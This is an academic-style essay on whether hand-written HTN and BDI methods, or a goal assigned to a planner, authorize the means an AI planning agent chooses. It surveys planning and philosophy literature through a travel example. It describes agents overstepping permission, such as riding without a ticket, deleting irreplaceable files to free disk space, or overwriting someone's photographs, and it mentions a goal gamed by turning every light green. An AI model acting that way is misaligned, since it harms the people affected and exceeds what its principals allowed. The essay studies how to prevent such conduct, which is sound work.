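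- If they set a standard for acceptable conduct, the planner would start returning plans that work but that somebody objects to, such as riding the bus without a ticket.

The methods give information about what the agent may do only in the last case. A single domain can contain methods of all three kinds, written in the same notation, so a reader may need to ask the designer which is which. Making methods part of a problem's definition doesn't turn them into permissions either. A benchmark problem about delivering packages has a set of correct solutions, but it involves no real trucks and no principal who could allow anyone to drive them.

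*A Semantics for HTN Methods* (Goldman 2009) gives the clearest examples of methods as standards. Goldman values methods partly because they let a designer stipulate that the agent will perform certain actions "just because I say so". In one example, people know that a medical treatment is associated with good outcomes but can't explain how it works. A planner that works from preconditions and effects would need a causal account before it included the treatment, but an HTN designer can write the treatment into the method without one. In another example, the agent keeps a fuel reserve for emergencies that the domain doesn't represent.

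Methods like these are instructions, and an instruction to do something normally includes permission to do it. But an instruction can give permission only to the extent that whoever issues it has the authority to. If a hospital's medical board adopts the treatment as its standard procedure, staff may have the hospital's permission to give it. But if a programmer read about the treatment and added it to the domain, nobody at the hospital has approved it, even though the planner will include it just as reliably. The patient hasn't agreed to the treatment in either case.

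Goldman also points out that a planner guarantees little about the methods it uses. The planner, SHOP2, is sound, so no method can lead to a plan that violates the preconditions in the domain, but a method may still be a poor one for its task. In one example, a rover clears dust off its solar array, drives to a rock and starts drilling. Drilling draws so much current that the array must be clear, and according to the planner's model it is. But the rover is in an area with dust storms, and a storm could cover the array again before the rover reaches the rock. To address this, Goldman adds a monitor to the method, which requires the program carrying out the plan to watch for this and deal with it.

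Without the monitor, the rover might begin drilling with a covered array, even though the method applied when the planner chose it. The designer probably meant to permit drilling only while the array was clear, and forgot that this could change. So a designer who permits a method's steps doesn't always permit them in every situation where the planner or agent would carry them out. The written conditions are evidence of when the designer wanted the agent to act, and they can be wrong like any other part of the domain.

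### Whose intent the methods record

The "user" in "user intent" is the designer, and so is the "I" in Goldman's phrase. Even if the methods record the designer's intent accurately, the designer may not speak for the principal.

A method's designer sometimes has the authority to authorize its subgoals. A traveler who writes methods for her own trips is both designer and principal. An organization can also ask a programmer to encode procedures that it has already approved, as NASA very likely had for the shuttle. But suppose a software company sells a travel agent program, and its designers write a method that buys insurance from a business partner with every ticket. A customer asks the program to get her to San Francisco, and it buys the insurance. If she never heard about the insurance and wouldn't have wanted it, she didn't authorize the purchase, even though the method applied and the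 designers intended it.

She could have authorized it by adopting the method, for example by reading a list of what the program does and telling it to go ahead. Her permission would then come from her own decision, no matter who had written the method.

Li, Cushing and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences*, describe a program that observes which plans a user carries out and learns a set of methods, with probabilities attached, that would generate similar plans. They contrast this with earlier work on learning HTNs, which dealt with physics or search control rather than preferences. If that user is also the principal, the methods will reflect how the principal likes to do things, even if the designer has never met the principal.

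A preference is still not permission, any more than a private wish is. People can give permission through conduct, for instance when a manager shows an assistant how she wants her trips booked. But the program in this paper requires only observations of the user's behavior, and the user may not mean to communicate anything by it.

### Methods that no person wrote

Some programs produce methods with no person writing them at all. Hogg (2011), in *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Traces and Semantically Annotated Tasks*, presents one called HTN-Maker. A person describes the actions and lists the tasks, stating for each task what must be true before and after it. HTN-Maker also needs example plans. It then works as follows:

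1. It searches the examples for stretches in which the agent accomplished one of the listed tasks.
2. It works backward through each stretch to explain how the steps accomplished the task.
3. It turns each explanation into a method, with conditions for when the method is valid.

In the travel domain, a person might define Travel as starting with At(Phx) and ending with At(SF). If an example plan consists of hitchhiking, HTN-Maker could learn a method that replaces Travel with Hitchhike. If another consists of boarding the bus, buying a ticket and getting out, the explanation would probably leave out the ticket, because buying it doesn't help bring about At(SF). The learned method could then allow travel without a ticket, even though the traveler in the example bought one.

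Hogg proves that HTN-Maker can learn, from finitely many examples, enough methods to solve every solvable problem that the listed tasks can express. This is useful, but in the travel domain such a set of methods must include hitchhiking or a ticketless ride, because an agent without money can still reach San Francisco. Hogg's tests suggest that the learned methods are valuable mainly as advice. In four of five domains where actions had predictable effects, planning with them was much faster than planning without a hierarchy.

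The algorithm in Lotinac and Jonsson's *Constructing Hierarchical Task Models Using Invariance Analysis* requires even less human input, building an HTN from a PDDL domain and one representative problem. It looks for sets of facts of which only one can be true at a time. In the travel domain, At(Phx), In(bus), In(train) and At(SF) form such a set. The resulting HTN has one type of task that achieves a fact by moving through such a set, and another that makes sure a single action's precondition holds and then applies the action. Before having the agent get out of the bus in San Francisco, the HTN would therefore have it achieve In(bus). Means-ends search produces the same subgoal, also because In(bus) is a precondition of getting out.

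A program can also generate BDI plan libraries. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, generates plans in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language, because writing them by hand is tedious and error-prone. ATL is a logic for stating what a group of agents can bring about no matter what the other agents do. In Léveillé's example game, two agents have to mine a treasure together, and each may mine only once. A person describes the game and writes the goal as a formula, which states that the agents can reach a state where both are at the treasure, neither has mined yet, and they can take the treasure in the next step. A program called a model checker determines whether they have a strategy for this. Léveillé's tool then produces plans from the strategies, covering every combination of facts that the agents might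 be unsure about.

An agent follows these plans as it would any others, using their triggers and context conditions, but a program found their steps by searching for a way to satisfy a formula. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone with the power to approve the plans has done so, because a rule that authorizes library plans but not steps found by search would make each of these plans both authorized and unauthorized. A game studio could read the generated library and adopt it, and its plans would then have the same standing as handwritten ones. This might take a lot of reading, since the tool generates plans for so many situations.

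### How many ways a library can run

Even if a principal has approved every plan in a library, the agent may combine those plans in ways that the principal never considered. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, worked out how many combinations there can be. They picture a library as a tree in which each goal has several plans and each plan has several subgoals. For simplicity, they assume that every goal has *j* applicable plans, that every plan has *k* subgoals except at the bottom of the tree, where plans have none, and that the tree contains *d* layers of goals. If nothing goes wrong and *k* is greater than 1, the number of ways to achieve the top goal is

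j^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1)).

For example, let *j* and *k* both be 2 and *d* be 3. The count builds up from the bottom of the tree:

- A goal in the lowest layer has two plans, so there are 2 ways to achieve it.
- A plan one level up has two such subgoals, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 ways to carry it out.
- The goal above has two such plans, so there are 4 + 4 = 8 ways to achieve it.
- A plan for the top goal has two of these subgoals, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 ways.
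- The top goal has two such plans, so there are 64 + 64 = 128 ways to achieve it.

The formula gives the same result, since (2³ − 1)/(2 − 1) = 7 and 2⁷ = 128. The tree contains 42 plans, so a patient reviewer could read all of them and even all 128 runs.

The number of successful runs grows enormously once the agent may try another plan after a failure. Suppose an agent can travel by bus or train, each journey has three steps, and after a failure at any step the agent can still try the other journey. Two runs succeed without any failure. In another six, the agent fails at one of the three steps of one journey and then completes the other, so there are eight successful runs instead of two. In the tree with 42 plans, allowing the agent to try other plans after a failure raises the number of successful runs from 128 to 6,332,669,231,104, and about 18 trillion other runs end in failure.

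Real libraries are less regular than this. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore also examined a workflow system with 57 goals at the carmaker Daimler. It has 294,912 successful runs without failure handling and almost a trillion with it, even if each of the lowest-level plans contains only one action. The system's developers had reported that, during testing, it was a big challenge to define context conditions that worked in every scenario.

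Designers have good reason to accept all these extra runs. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's calculations, each action has a 5% chance of failing, each goal has three plans, and each plan has three subgoals. With three layers of goals, the agent fails at its top goal 72% of the time if it can't try other plans, and less than 1% of the time if it can.

The counts also depend on treating every complete run as different. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) uses a weaker standard, which only requires tests to exercise each branch of the program at least once. For the tree with 42 plans, 141 tests are enough. Winikoff notes that programmers generally regard this standard as a minimum, and that there are arguments for the stricter one when a program's behavior depends on what it has already done. Testing each branch once can show that the agent behaves acceptably when it uses a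 particular plan, but may miss a problem that appears only when that plan follows another.

### When permissions do not combine

A large number of runs doesn't in itself show that any of them lacks permission. A manager who lets employees choose their own hours between eight and six has permitted more schedules than anyone could list. An unusual schedule isn't unauthorized just because the manager never pictured it, and general permissions would be of little use if it were.

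Permission to do either of two things isn't always permission to do both. Suppose an agent has one written plan for going by bus and another for going by train, and each has it buy a ticket before boarding. The agent buys a bus ticket, finds that the bus is full, and then buys a train ticket as well. Both purchases come from written plans whose conditions held. But if the principal agreed to pay one fare for the trip, the second purchase exceeds the agent's permission, although the agent would have been allowed to buy a train ticket if it had started with the train.

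In Goldman's example, a designer writes a method that sends a vehicle to photograph a place on a map. The method is guaranteed to succeed when there is one place to photograph, but with two, the planner may interleave the trips, moving the vehicle toward the first place, then toward the second, then back toward the first. Goldman shows that the resulting plans can be arbitrarily bad. A designer who approved of driving to each place may not have approved of driving back and forth between them.

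De Silva and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which a Mars rover has to send soil results from two locations. The written task for a soil experiment ends with connecting to the lander, sending the results and disconnecting. Doing the task twice makes the rover disconnect and reconnect for no reason, although neither experiment contains a needless step on its own. They take the written task apart so that the rover connects once, sends both sets of results and disconnects.

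The repaired plan is shorter, but unlike the written task, it has the rover keep the connection open while it drives to the second location and examines the soil there. De Silva and colleagues assume that an open connection uses very little battery power, in which case the designer would probably be happy with the change. If the connection used a lot of power, the designer might have included the disconnection to save it. The written steps are the same in both cases, so someone has to know why the designer included the disconnection to tell whether the rover may skip it.

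### What checking the methods can establish

A defender of written methods could reply that there are ways to check a whole set of methods at once, so nobody needs to inspect trillions of runs one by one. The simplest are static checks, which examine a method's description without running a planner. *More than a Name?*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, surveys several. In standard HTN planning, a compound task is just a name, so no method can fail to match it. But some planners also let designers state a compound task's preconditions and effects, and researchers have proposed criteria for which methods may then implement it.

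The weakest criterion requires each precondition of the task to be a precondition of some step in the method, and one that no other step is meant to supply. Each effect of the task must also be an effect of some step. Suppose Gobybus has the precondition At(Phx) and the effect At(SF). The original method passes because boarding requires At(Phx) and getting out adds At(SF). If the designer forgot the last step, the method would fail. But a method that left out the ticket would pass, and so would one that took the agent to San Francisco and then back to Phoenix, if the domain had a return bus. Bercher and colleagues say that this criterion prevents the most obvious mistakes but leaves it unclear whether a method does what the user intended.

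Other checks examine the plans that the methods produce. Goldman checked the photography method this way, using a program that lists the possible sequences of actions. He let the program insert extra movements anywhere, to represent whatever other methods might be doing at the same time. This approach will eventually find any problem that interleaving could cause, though it may also report some that could never arise. Goldman wanted the vehicle to always get closer to its target during the approach, and the program found plans in which it didn't. He then added a protection to the method that stops other tasks from moving the vehicle until it arrives. This prevented the program from inserting the extra movements, but the vehicle could still do other things on the way, such as transmit data.

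Goldman checked these sequences by reading them and left automation for future work. He suggested model checking, in which a program tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a system, often without considering each run individually. Winikoff and Cranefield also thought it promising for BDI agents, partly because results about separate subgoals can be combined. In 2014, however, it worked only for quite small agent systems, and one of the main efforts to apply it to BDI programs left out failure handling, which accounts for most of the runs.

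A successful check like this establishes that every run has a certain property, but someone still has to choose the right property. Winikoff and Cranefield make a related point about testing, where a run can succeed without being correct. For example, a traffic control agent might achieve its goal by turning every light at an intersection green. A run can also fail and still be correct, as when an agent that is supposed to route cars across a bridge gives up because an accident has blocked the bridge.

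A principal can supply the property that a model checker verifies. Suppose a traveler tells her agent to get her to San Francisco by any means, as long as it pays for every ride and buys no more than one ticket. A model checker might then show that every run of the library meets both conditions. If the model is accurate, every run falls within what she allowed, including runs nobody has looked at, which answers the worry about combinations.

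But her permission comes from what she told the agent, not from the methods. The check shows only that the agent will stay within that permission, and it would have been just as useful if the agent had found its plans by search. The written methods pass the check, while the original travel domain fails it under means-ends search because it allows the ticketless rides. So the methods make it easier to keep the agent within its permission.

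### What a missing method expresses

If including a step in a method can express permission, leaving one out might express refusal, and some researchers write as if it does. De Silva and colleagues hold that, strictly speaking, a plan must parse to respect user intent, so the agent may do only what the programmer finds acceptable.

In Goldman's semantics, the "nothing else" comes from a statement for each task that lists its methods and treats them as the only ones. Without it, he could prove what may happen when an agent performs a task but not what must happen. That gives a logician good reason to treat the list as complete, but it doesn't show that the designer considered the alternatives and rejected them.

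In many domains, human experts can supply some methods but not a complete list, which is why Kambhampati and colleagues developed their approach to planning. A method may be missing because the designer disapproved of the plan, never thought of it, thought it too rare to include, or ran out of time.

People sometimes express refusal by leaving something out. If a company gives its employees a list of approved hotels, they understand that other hotels are not approved because they know the company presents the list as complete. A designer can do something similar by declaring the methods complete for a condition. Without such a declaration, we have to guess from the circumstances whether an omission is a refusal.

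In the travel domain, the designer wrote an action for hitchhiking but no method that uses it, so the omission is fairly likely to be deliberate, although the action might be left over from another project or serve some other task. The lack of a method for buying the ticket before boarding is more likely an oversight.

Learned methods lack even these clues. If HTN-Maker has no method for hitchhiking, this may only mean that nobody hitchhiked in the examples. Li and colleagues recognize a version of this problem: they first assume that the plans a user carries out accurately reflect the user's preferences, then extend their approach to cases where the preferred plan is often impossible. For example, someone who prefers the train but lives where it rarely runs will mostly take the bus, and a program that inferred preferences directly from those journeys would conclude that the person likes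 buses.

The difference between refusal and oversight matters most when none of the written methods will work. Suppose the agent has no money for either journey, and hitchhiking is legal. If the designer speaks for the principal and left out hitchhiking on purpose, the designer has told the agent not to do it. If the designer overlooked it, nobody has decided whether the agent may hitchhike, and any permission would have to come from the principal's request to get to San Francisco.

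## Does assigning a goal authorize the means a planner finds?

An agent without money can reach San Francisco only by hitchhiking or by riding without a ticket, and no written method covers either. The case for letting it hitchhike anyway goes as follows:

1. By assigning the goal At(SF), the principal permitted the agent to achieve it.
2. Permission to achieve a goal includes permission to take the means to it.
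3. Hitchhiking is a means to At(SF).

If this argument works, it works for any goal and any means. Assigning a goal would authorize every subgoal that a planner finds by searching for ways to achieve it, and nobody would need to write a method to authorize those subgoals. The argument depends mainly on the claim that permission to pursue a goal includes permission to use the means to it, which resembles some well-known ideas in philosophy.

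### Willing an end and willing the means

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that whoever wills an end also wills the means that are "indispensably necessary" and in their power, so far as reason governs what they do. On this view, a principal who wants the agent in San Francisco but refuses to let it leave Phoenix is being irrational.

Kant's principle is too narrow to support the argument. It covers only necessary means, and hitchhiking isn't necessary for an agent that could also ride without a ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) adds that the principle should refer to means a person *believes* to be necessary, because failing to will a means one doesn't know about isn't incoherent. A principal who hasn't seen the planner's output may have no view on its subgoals.

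Philosophers also disagree about what the principle requires. On a *narrow-scope* reading, a person who wills an end must will the means. On a *wide-scope* reading, the person must either will the means or give up the end. Under the wide-scope reading, a principal who learns that the agent can get to San Francisco only by selling her watch can cancel the trip instead of agreeing to the sale.

### Reasons for the means

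A related debate is about whether a reason to achieve an end is also a reason to take the means. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) defends the "facilitative principle", which says that if a person has a reason to do something, and no other reason defeats it, they have a reason to carry out any one (but only one) of the available plans that would make it possible. Someone with a reason to be in Oxford therefore has a reason to drive there, take the train or bus, or ask a friend for a lift.

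Raz is stricter about the steps within a plan. A person has a reason to take a step only if they have adopted the plan it belongs to and the plan is still reasonably likely to work. For example, someone who should visit their grandmother on Easter Island today has no reason to buy a plane ticket if an air strike has stopped the flights.

Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, argue against liberal principles, on which a reason for an end is a reason for anything that helps to bring it about. In one example, a president has a mild headache and could end it by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill the president and hundreds of thousands of others. A liberal principle implies that the president has a reason to launch the missile. Some philosophers, including Niko Kolodny, reply that the president does have this reason,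 but that it sounds absurd to mention because other reasons outweigh it so heavily. Kiesewetter and Gertken doubt this explanation, because the reasons to save a thousand valuable paintings heavily outweigh the reasons to save a single other one, yet it doesn't sound odd to say that there is a reason to save the single painting.

They propose instead that a reason for an end is a reason to take *some* means to it, not a separate reason to take each one. They illustrate this with the donkey that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. The donkey had no decisive reason to choose one pile over the other, but it did have a decisive reason to eat a pile of hay, which it could have done by eating either one.

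These principles concern reasons for taking a means, which are different from permission to take it. Someone who can arrive on time only by stealing a neighbor's car may have a reason to take it, but they don't have the neighbor's permission. A company can also permit an employee to fly when the employee has no reason to travel. In Raz's view, reasons exist whether or not anyone recognizes them, whereas permission exists only if someone gives it. So even if a liberal principle were true, it would show only that there is a reason for the agent to hitchhike.

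A rule that passed permission down from goals to means would run into similar problems. Kiesewetter and Gertken describe a chain that begins with a reason to make a friend happy. Buying him a present would make him happy, stealing his money would pay for the present, and killing him would make it possible to steal the money. Each act is a means to the one before, but killing him defeats the purpose of the chain. To block this, they consider passing reasons down only from ends worth pursuing for their own sake. The reason to make the friend happy would then not support killing him, because killing him is not a means to making him happy.

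The requirement that the final state satisfy the entire goal gives some protection against such chains, because a means to a means can't undo a condition that the goal includes. But this protects only what the principal wrote down. Suppose she sends the agent to San Francisco to deliver a watch, but assigns only the goal At(SF). If the domain includes an action for selling the watch, the planner could have the agent sell it to pay for the ticket, and the plan would still count as a solution.

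### Necessary means and landmarks

The argument from goals to means is most convincing when the principal's goal leaves no alternative. In planning, the subgoals that no plan can avoid are called landmarks, and the planner LAMA counts them. A fact that is false at the start is a landmark exactly when no plan remains after every action that adds it is deleted.

Suppose again that the agent has a watch to sell but no money, and needs the right ticket to get off the bus or train. The landmarks then depend on which journeys the domain includes.

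| Journeys in the domain | have(money) | have(busticket) | In(bus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, train and hitchhiking | Not a landmark | Not a landmark | Not a landmark |
| Bus and train | Landmark | Not a landmark | Not a landmark |
| Bus only | Landmark | Landmark | Landmark |

There is a good argument that permission to pursue a goal extends to its landmarks. If the bus is the only way to travel and the principal forbids the agent to board it, she has assigned a goal that the agent has no permitted way to achieve. That would be a strange reading of her assignment, so she has presumably permitted the agent to board. The law of agency supports this, since implied authority covers acts necessary to achieve the principal's objectives.

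However, a landmark is necessary only within the designer's domain. Deleting the hitchhiking action makes have(money) a landmark, even though the principal hasn't changed her mind. She might have been willing to send the agent its fare, but the domain contains no action for asking her. Even when a means is necessary, the principal may prefer to give up the goal. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the only way to improve a college's policy is to kill an old don who resists every change. The killing is still unacceptable, so the improvement is not worth pursuing.

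Landmarks also leave some choices open. If the agent could either borrow money or sell the watch, have(money) would still be a landmark, but the goal wouldn't determine which the agent should do. And if the watch belonged to someone else, the principal couldn't authorize its sale by assigning a goal that required it.

Assigning a goal plausibly authorizes a landmark if the landmark is necessary in the real world, the principal knew or should have expected this, and she has the power to permit it. Boarding the bus easily meets these conditions if everyone knows that only the bus goes to San Francisco. Selling her watch may not meet them, even if the planner finds no other way to pay.

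A means chosen from several needs more support, because the principal can want the goal and reject that means without contradiction. The encyclopedia describes someone who ought to take a job in Alaska and could fly there or travel free on a merchant ship. Flying would cost more than the job pays, so a person can accept the job and refuse to fly. Similarly, permitting an agent to get to San Francisco doesn't permit every way of getting there.

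The agent needs some indication that the principal would accept the means it chose. She might have said that any legal route will do, or the means might be so ordinary that she would expect the agent to use it. If the bus and the train both meet this standard, the agent can choose either without separate permission. Hitchhiking is harder to justify, because many people who would send an assistant to San Francisco wouldn't expect the assistant to get into a stranger's car.

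### Does listing an action permit it?

A defender of search might reply that the planner uses only actions the designer listed. The designer wrote the hitchhiking action, knew that the planner could use any action for any goal, and released the domain anyway. If the designer had the power to give permission, releasing the domain with that knowledge might look like giving it.

An action description only specifies when an agent can take a step and what the step changes. An agent may be able to take a step without having permission to take it for every purpose. For example, an employee may be allowed to buy train tickets with the company's card for business trips but not for vacations, although the purchase is the same. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, similarly argues that a reason to take a means is a reason to take it *for the sake of* a particular end.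 A classical action description doesn't include this purpose, so the planner can't distinguish a business ticket from a vacation ticket unless the designer describes them as different actions.

The ticketless rides raise a more serious difficulty. In the original travel domain, riding the bus without a ticket consists of boarding and getting out, which are also steps in the paid journey. If listing an action authorized it separately from the others, anyone who authorized the paid journey would also have authorized the unpaid one. The unpaid plan is a problem because it leaves out the ticket purchase, and checking its actions one at a time cannot reveal that omission.

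Nor can the designer have considered every action that a general description covers, such as deleting each particular file on a disk.

### Authorization by prohibition

A designer could let the planner use any means that the rules don't forbid, instead of approving means one by one. Weld and Etzioni (1994) propose a way to do this in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, even if ordered to. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that it hasn't backed up to tape. In another, a construction robot repairs a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

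Weld and Etzioni add two kinds of constraint to a classical planner. A *dont-disturb* constraint protects a condition throughout the plan and takes priority over the goal. For example, an agent ordered to free disk space should refuse if it can free enough only by deleting valuable files. A *restore* constraint requires the agent to clean up after itself, but the goal takes priority over it. An agent that decompresses old mail to search it should compress the mail again afterward, but it should still carry out the order if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed.

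Let W₀ describe the initial state, Wⱼ the state after the plan's *j*th action, and Wₙ the final state. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every *j* and every way θ of filling in C's variables,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on its left implies the condition on its right. A plan satisfies restore(C) for a goal G if, for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

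Under both definitions, the agent is responsible only for new violations. If a constraint protects the privacy of someone's files and one of those files is readable at the start, the agent doesn't have to fix it. This also prevents dont-disturb constraints from conflicting with each other, because an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing.

To protect the documents, a designer could write

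dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

which means that every file must either be on tape or still exist. Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex. It compares the effect of the deletion with the constraint and calculates that there will be a violation unless the paper is on tape. It then considers four possible responses:

- *Disavow* the problem, if the effect was already true at the start. This doesn't apply, because the paper still exists.
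- *Confront* it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. This doesn't apply either, because deleting the paper always removes it.
- *Evade* it by satisfying the constraint in another way. The planner can have the agent copy the paper to tape first.
- *Refuse* the action and look for another way to free up space.

Checking one action against one constraint is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Refusing actions can speed up planning by removing branches from the search, but it can also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or never stop.

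If the planner evades the violation, it adopts the subgoal of backing up the paper. The principal didn't assign this subgoal, and it does nothing to free disk space. The subgoal's authority has to come from whoever wrote the constraint, if that person had the power to require backups.

For restore constraints, by contrast, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds cleanup goals and abandons any it can't achieve. This can leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided. Weld and Etzioni report that this didn't happen in the cases they investigated, partly because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

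### What the prohibitions leave out

In the travel domain, a dont-disturb constraint can require the agent to pay its fare without treating a ticket as a physical necessity:

dont-disturb(¬In(bus) ∨ have(busticket)).

The agent is not on the bus at the start, so boarding without a ticket would be a violation. The planner can avoid this by having the agent buy a ticket first. If the agent is already on the bus with neither a ticket nor money, the constraint is false from the start, so the agent may stay on and get out in San Francisco. The planner could find no plan for this second case when the ticket was a precondition for getting out.

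However, the constraint excludes the written method for Gobybus, in which the agent boards before buying a ticket, and it doesn't stop the agent from hitchhiking. The designer could add a constraint against being in San Francisco without a ticket, but the agent could then buy a bus ticket and hitchhike. No further constraint on the domain's existing facts can exclude that plan and still allow the agent to buy a ticket, board and get out, because every state in the hitchhiking plan also occurs in this bus journey. The designer would need to add a new fact, such as one that records whether the agent has hitchhiked.

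A planner doesn't avoid a harm that nobody has listed. Suppose the agent gets around the backup constraint by copying the paper onto a tape that holds someone's only family photographs. Unless a constraint protects the contents of that tape, the plan passes every check. The agent has only weak permission to overwrite the photographs, because the designer never decided to allow it.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that their constraints don't cover everything. Some goals require an agent to use things up, and they note that an omelet requires broken eggs, but it is hard to specify how many. Their planner also relies on the simplifying assumptions of classical planning. Later research has made prohibitions easier to enforce, though someone still has to write them. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022), Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues study problems in which a given condition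 must stay false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during its search which states inevitably lead to that condition, so it can avoid them earlier. This often worked better than only discarding states in which the condition was already true.

### Avoiding side effects

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues try to reduce harm without listing every prohibition. They define a side effect as any change the plan causes that the goal didn't explicitly prescribe. Their simplest method looks for a plan that changes as few facts as possible beyond those in the goal.

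A planner that minimizes side effects gives the wrong answer in the original travel domain. For an agent that starts with money, every journey has the side effect that the agent is no longer in Phoenix. Hitchhiking and the ticketless rides have no other side effects, but buying a ticket adds a second, so the planner would reject both paid journeys. The principal may want an unprescribed change, or owe it to someone else.

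Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that counting changes doesn't distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones, so they also consider how a plan affects other agents. In one example, a robot truck has to reach a factory but spreads oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the animals can achieve none of these goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a better plan blocks only one of the goals. The raccoon can then still reach the fountain, but not by the route it had planned, so Klassen and colleagues measure interference with plans separately from interference with goals.

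To find the better plan, their program adds steps to the planning problem. Once the truck has reached the factory, the planner simulates each animal's attempt to reach its goal from the resulting state, and adds a penalty for every goal that is out of reach. The plan with the lowest total penalty blocks the fewest goals, or the least important ones if the designer gives them different weights. Finding it took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for an ordinary plan. Across all their tests, avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as standard planning.

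This approach still depends on a list, but of other agents' possible goals rather than of harms. If nobody includes the bus company's goal of collecting fares, the planner has no reason to avoid a ticketless ride. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the listed goals might even disrupt unlisted ones more. The domain must also be able to represent the harm, such as whether a vase is broken, and designers of handwritten domains often leave out such facts. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that underspecified goals may become an important problem for future symbolic planners.

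### Judging a whole plan

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) propose a way to check whether a plan is morally permissible. A modeler assigns a number to each action and each fact, with negative numbers for bad ones, and a program can test the plan against several ethical principles. They illustrate the principles with two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, an agent can pull a lever to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a man off a bridge into its path.

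| Principle | What the plan must satisfy | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action is bad in itself | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable final state is better | Permissible | Permissible |
| Do no harm | Skipping actions would not avoid any harm in the final state | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in the final state is a means to the goal | Permissible | Impermissible |
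| Double effect | No bad actions, no bad goals, no instrumental harm, some good goal and a good outcome overall | Permissible | Impermissible |

A program can check for bad actions quickly, but Lindner and colleagues prove that the other tests are hard in general. One reason is that several actions may contribute to the same result. In one of their examples, a plan makes an object visible by switching on a lamp and lighting a candle. Either light alone is bright enough, so a program has to remove both to detect that lighting the room is a means to the goal. A long plan can contain a very large number of such combinations of effects. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, a 2022 paper, builds on this work and defines similar tests for deontology, utilitarianism and doing no harm.

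These tests could catch some plans that action-by-action checks miss, but they depend on the numbers the modeler assigns. If the modeler marks boarding the bus as bad, both the paid and unpaid journeys fail the deontology test. If the modeler marks nothing as bad, neither journey violates the rule against causing harm. To distinguish the two, the modeler would have to add a fact for traveling without paying and give it a negative number.

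The test for instrumental harm can depend on how the designer describes an action. Suppose the designer marks the loss of paper.tex as harmful. The rule against causing harm forbids deleting it, because the paper would survive if the agent skipped the deletion. But if the action lists removing the paper and freeing disk space as separate effects, the goal would still be achieved without the first effect, so the loss counts as a side effect and the rule against instrumental harm permits it. If the domain instead calculates free space from the remaining files, the loss becomes a means to the goal, and the same rule forbids it. The designer's choice between these descriptions can't affect whether the principal allowed the agent to delete her only copy of the paper.

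## Planners that may leave the written library

Under the written travel methods, an agent without money can't reach San Francisco, while a planner that searches the same actions might put it on a bus without a ticket. Several research groups have built planners that combine written methods with search, mainly because nobody can write a method for every situation. Xiao, Herzig and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with Task Insertion and State Constraints*, point out that supplying every method for every compound task is usually a challenge, and that an incomplete set can't produce all the plans people want. Kambhampati and colleagues also wanted to answer a complaint from researchers who build reactive agents, that HTN planning leaves an agent less able to respond to situations the method writer didn't anticipate.

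The planners differ in what they let search add to a plan, and therefore in how much control the designer keeps by writing methods.

### Declaring where the methods are complete

Kambhampati and colleagues let the designer declare, one condition at a time, which parts of a domain the methods cover. The declaration hierarchicalized(At(SF)) means that every desirable plan for reaching San Francisco fits a compound task that has At(SF) as a primary effect. Their rule of choosing the most abstract step leaves only Travel and hitchhiking as ways to achieve At(SF). If the designer has made the declaration, the planner discards hitchhiking; otherwise it keeps hitchhiking as an option but tries Travel first.

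| | Agent with money | Agent without money |
|---|---|---|
| Methods declared complete for At(SF) | Bus or train, with a ticket | No plan |
| No declaration | Bus or train preferred, hitchhiking also allowed | Hitchhiking |

The same rule excludes the ticketless rides from both rows. Kambhampati and colleagues criticize an earlier hybrid planner, DPOCL, for considering a compound task and the actions inside it at the same time. In the travel domain, that would allow the ticketless rides again.

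If the designer speaks for the principal, the agent can treat a declaration for At(SF) as a refusal to let it hitchhike. But a missing declaration doesn't mean the designer permits hitchhiking. Kambhampati and colleagues expect designers to keep adding methods as they gain experience, so the designer may just not have written one yet. An agent that hitchhikes in the meantime has at most weak permission.

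They also mention that a designer could limit a declaration to certain circumstances. For example, the designer could declare the methods complete for At(SF) only when the agent has money. The agent would then hitchhike only if it couldn't pay for a ticket. This declaration is close to a written rule about when hitchhiking is acceptable, although the designer might intend it only as a statement about which cases the methods cover.

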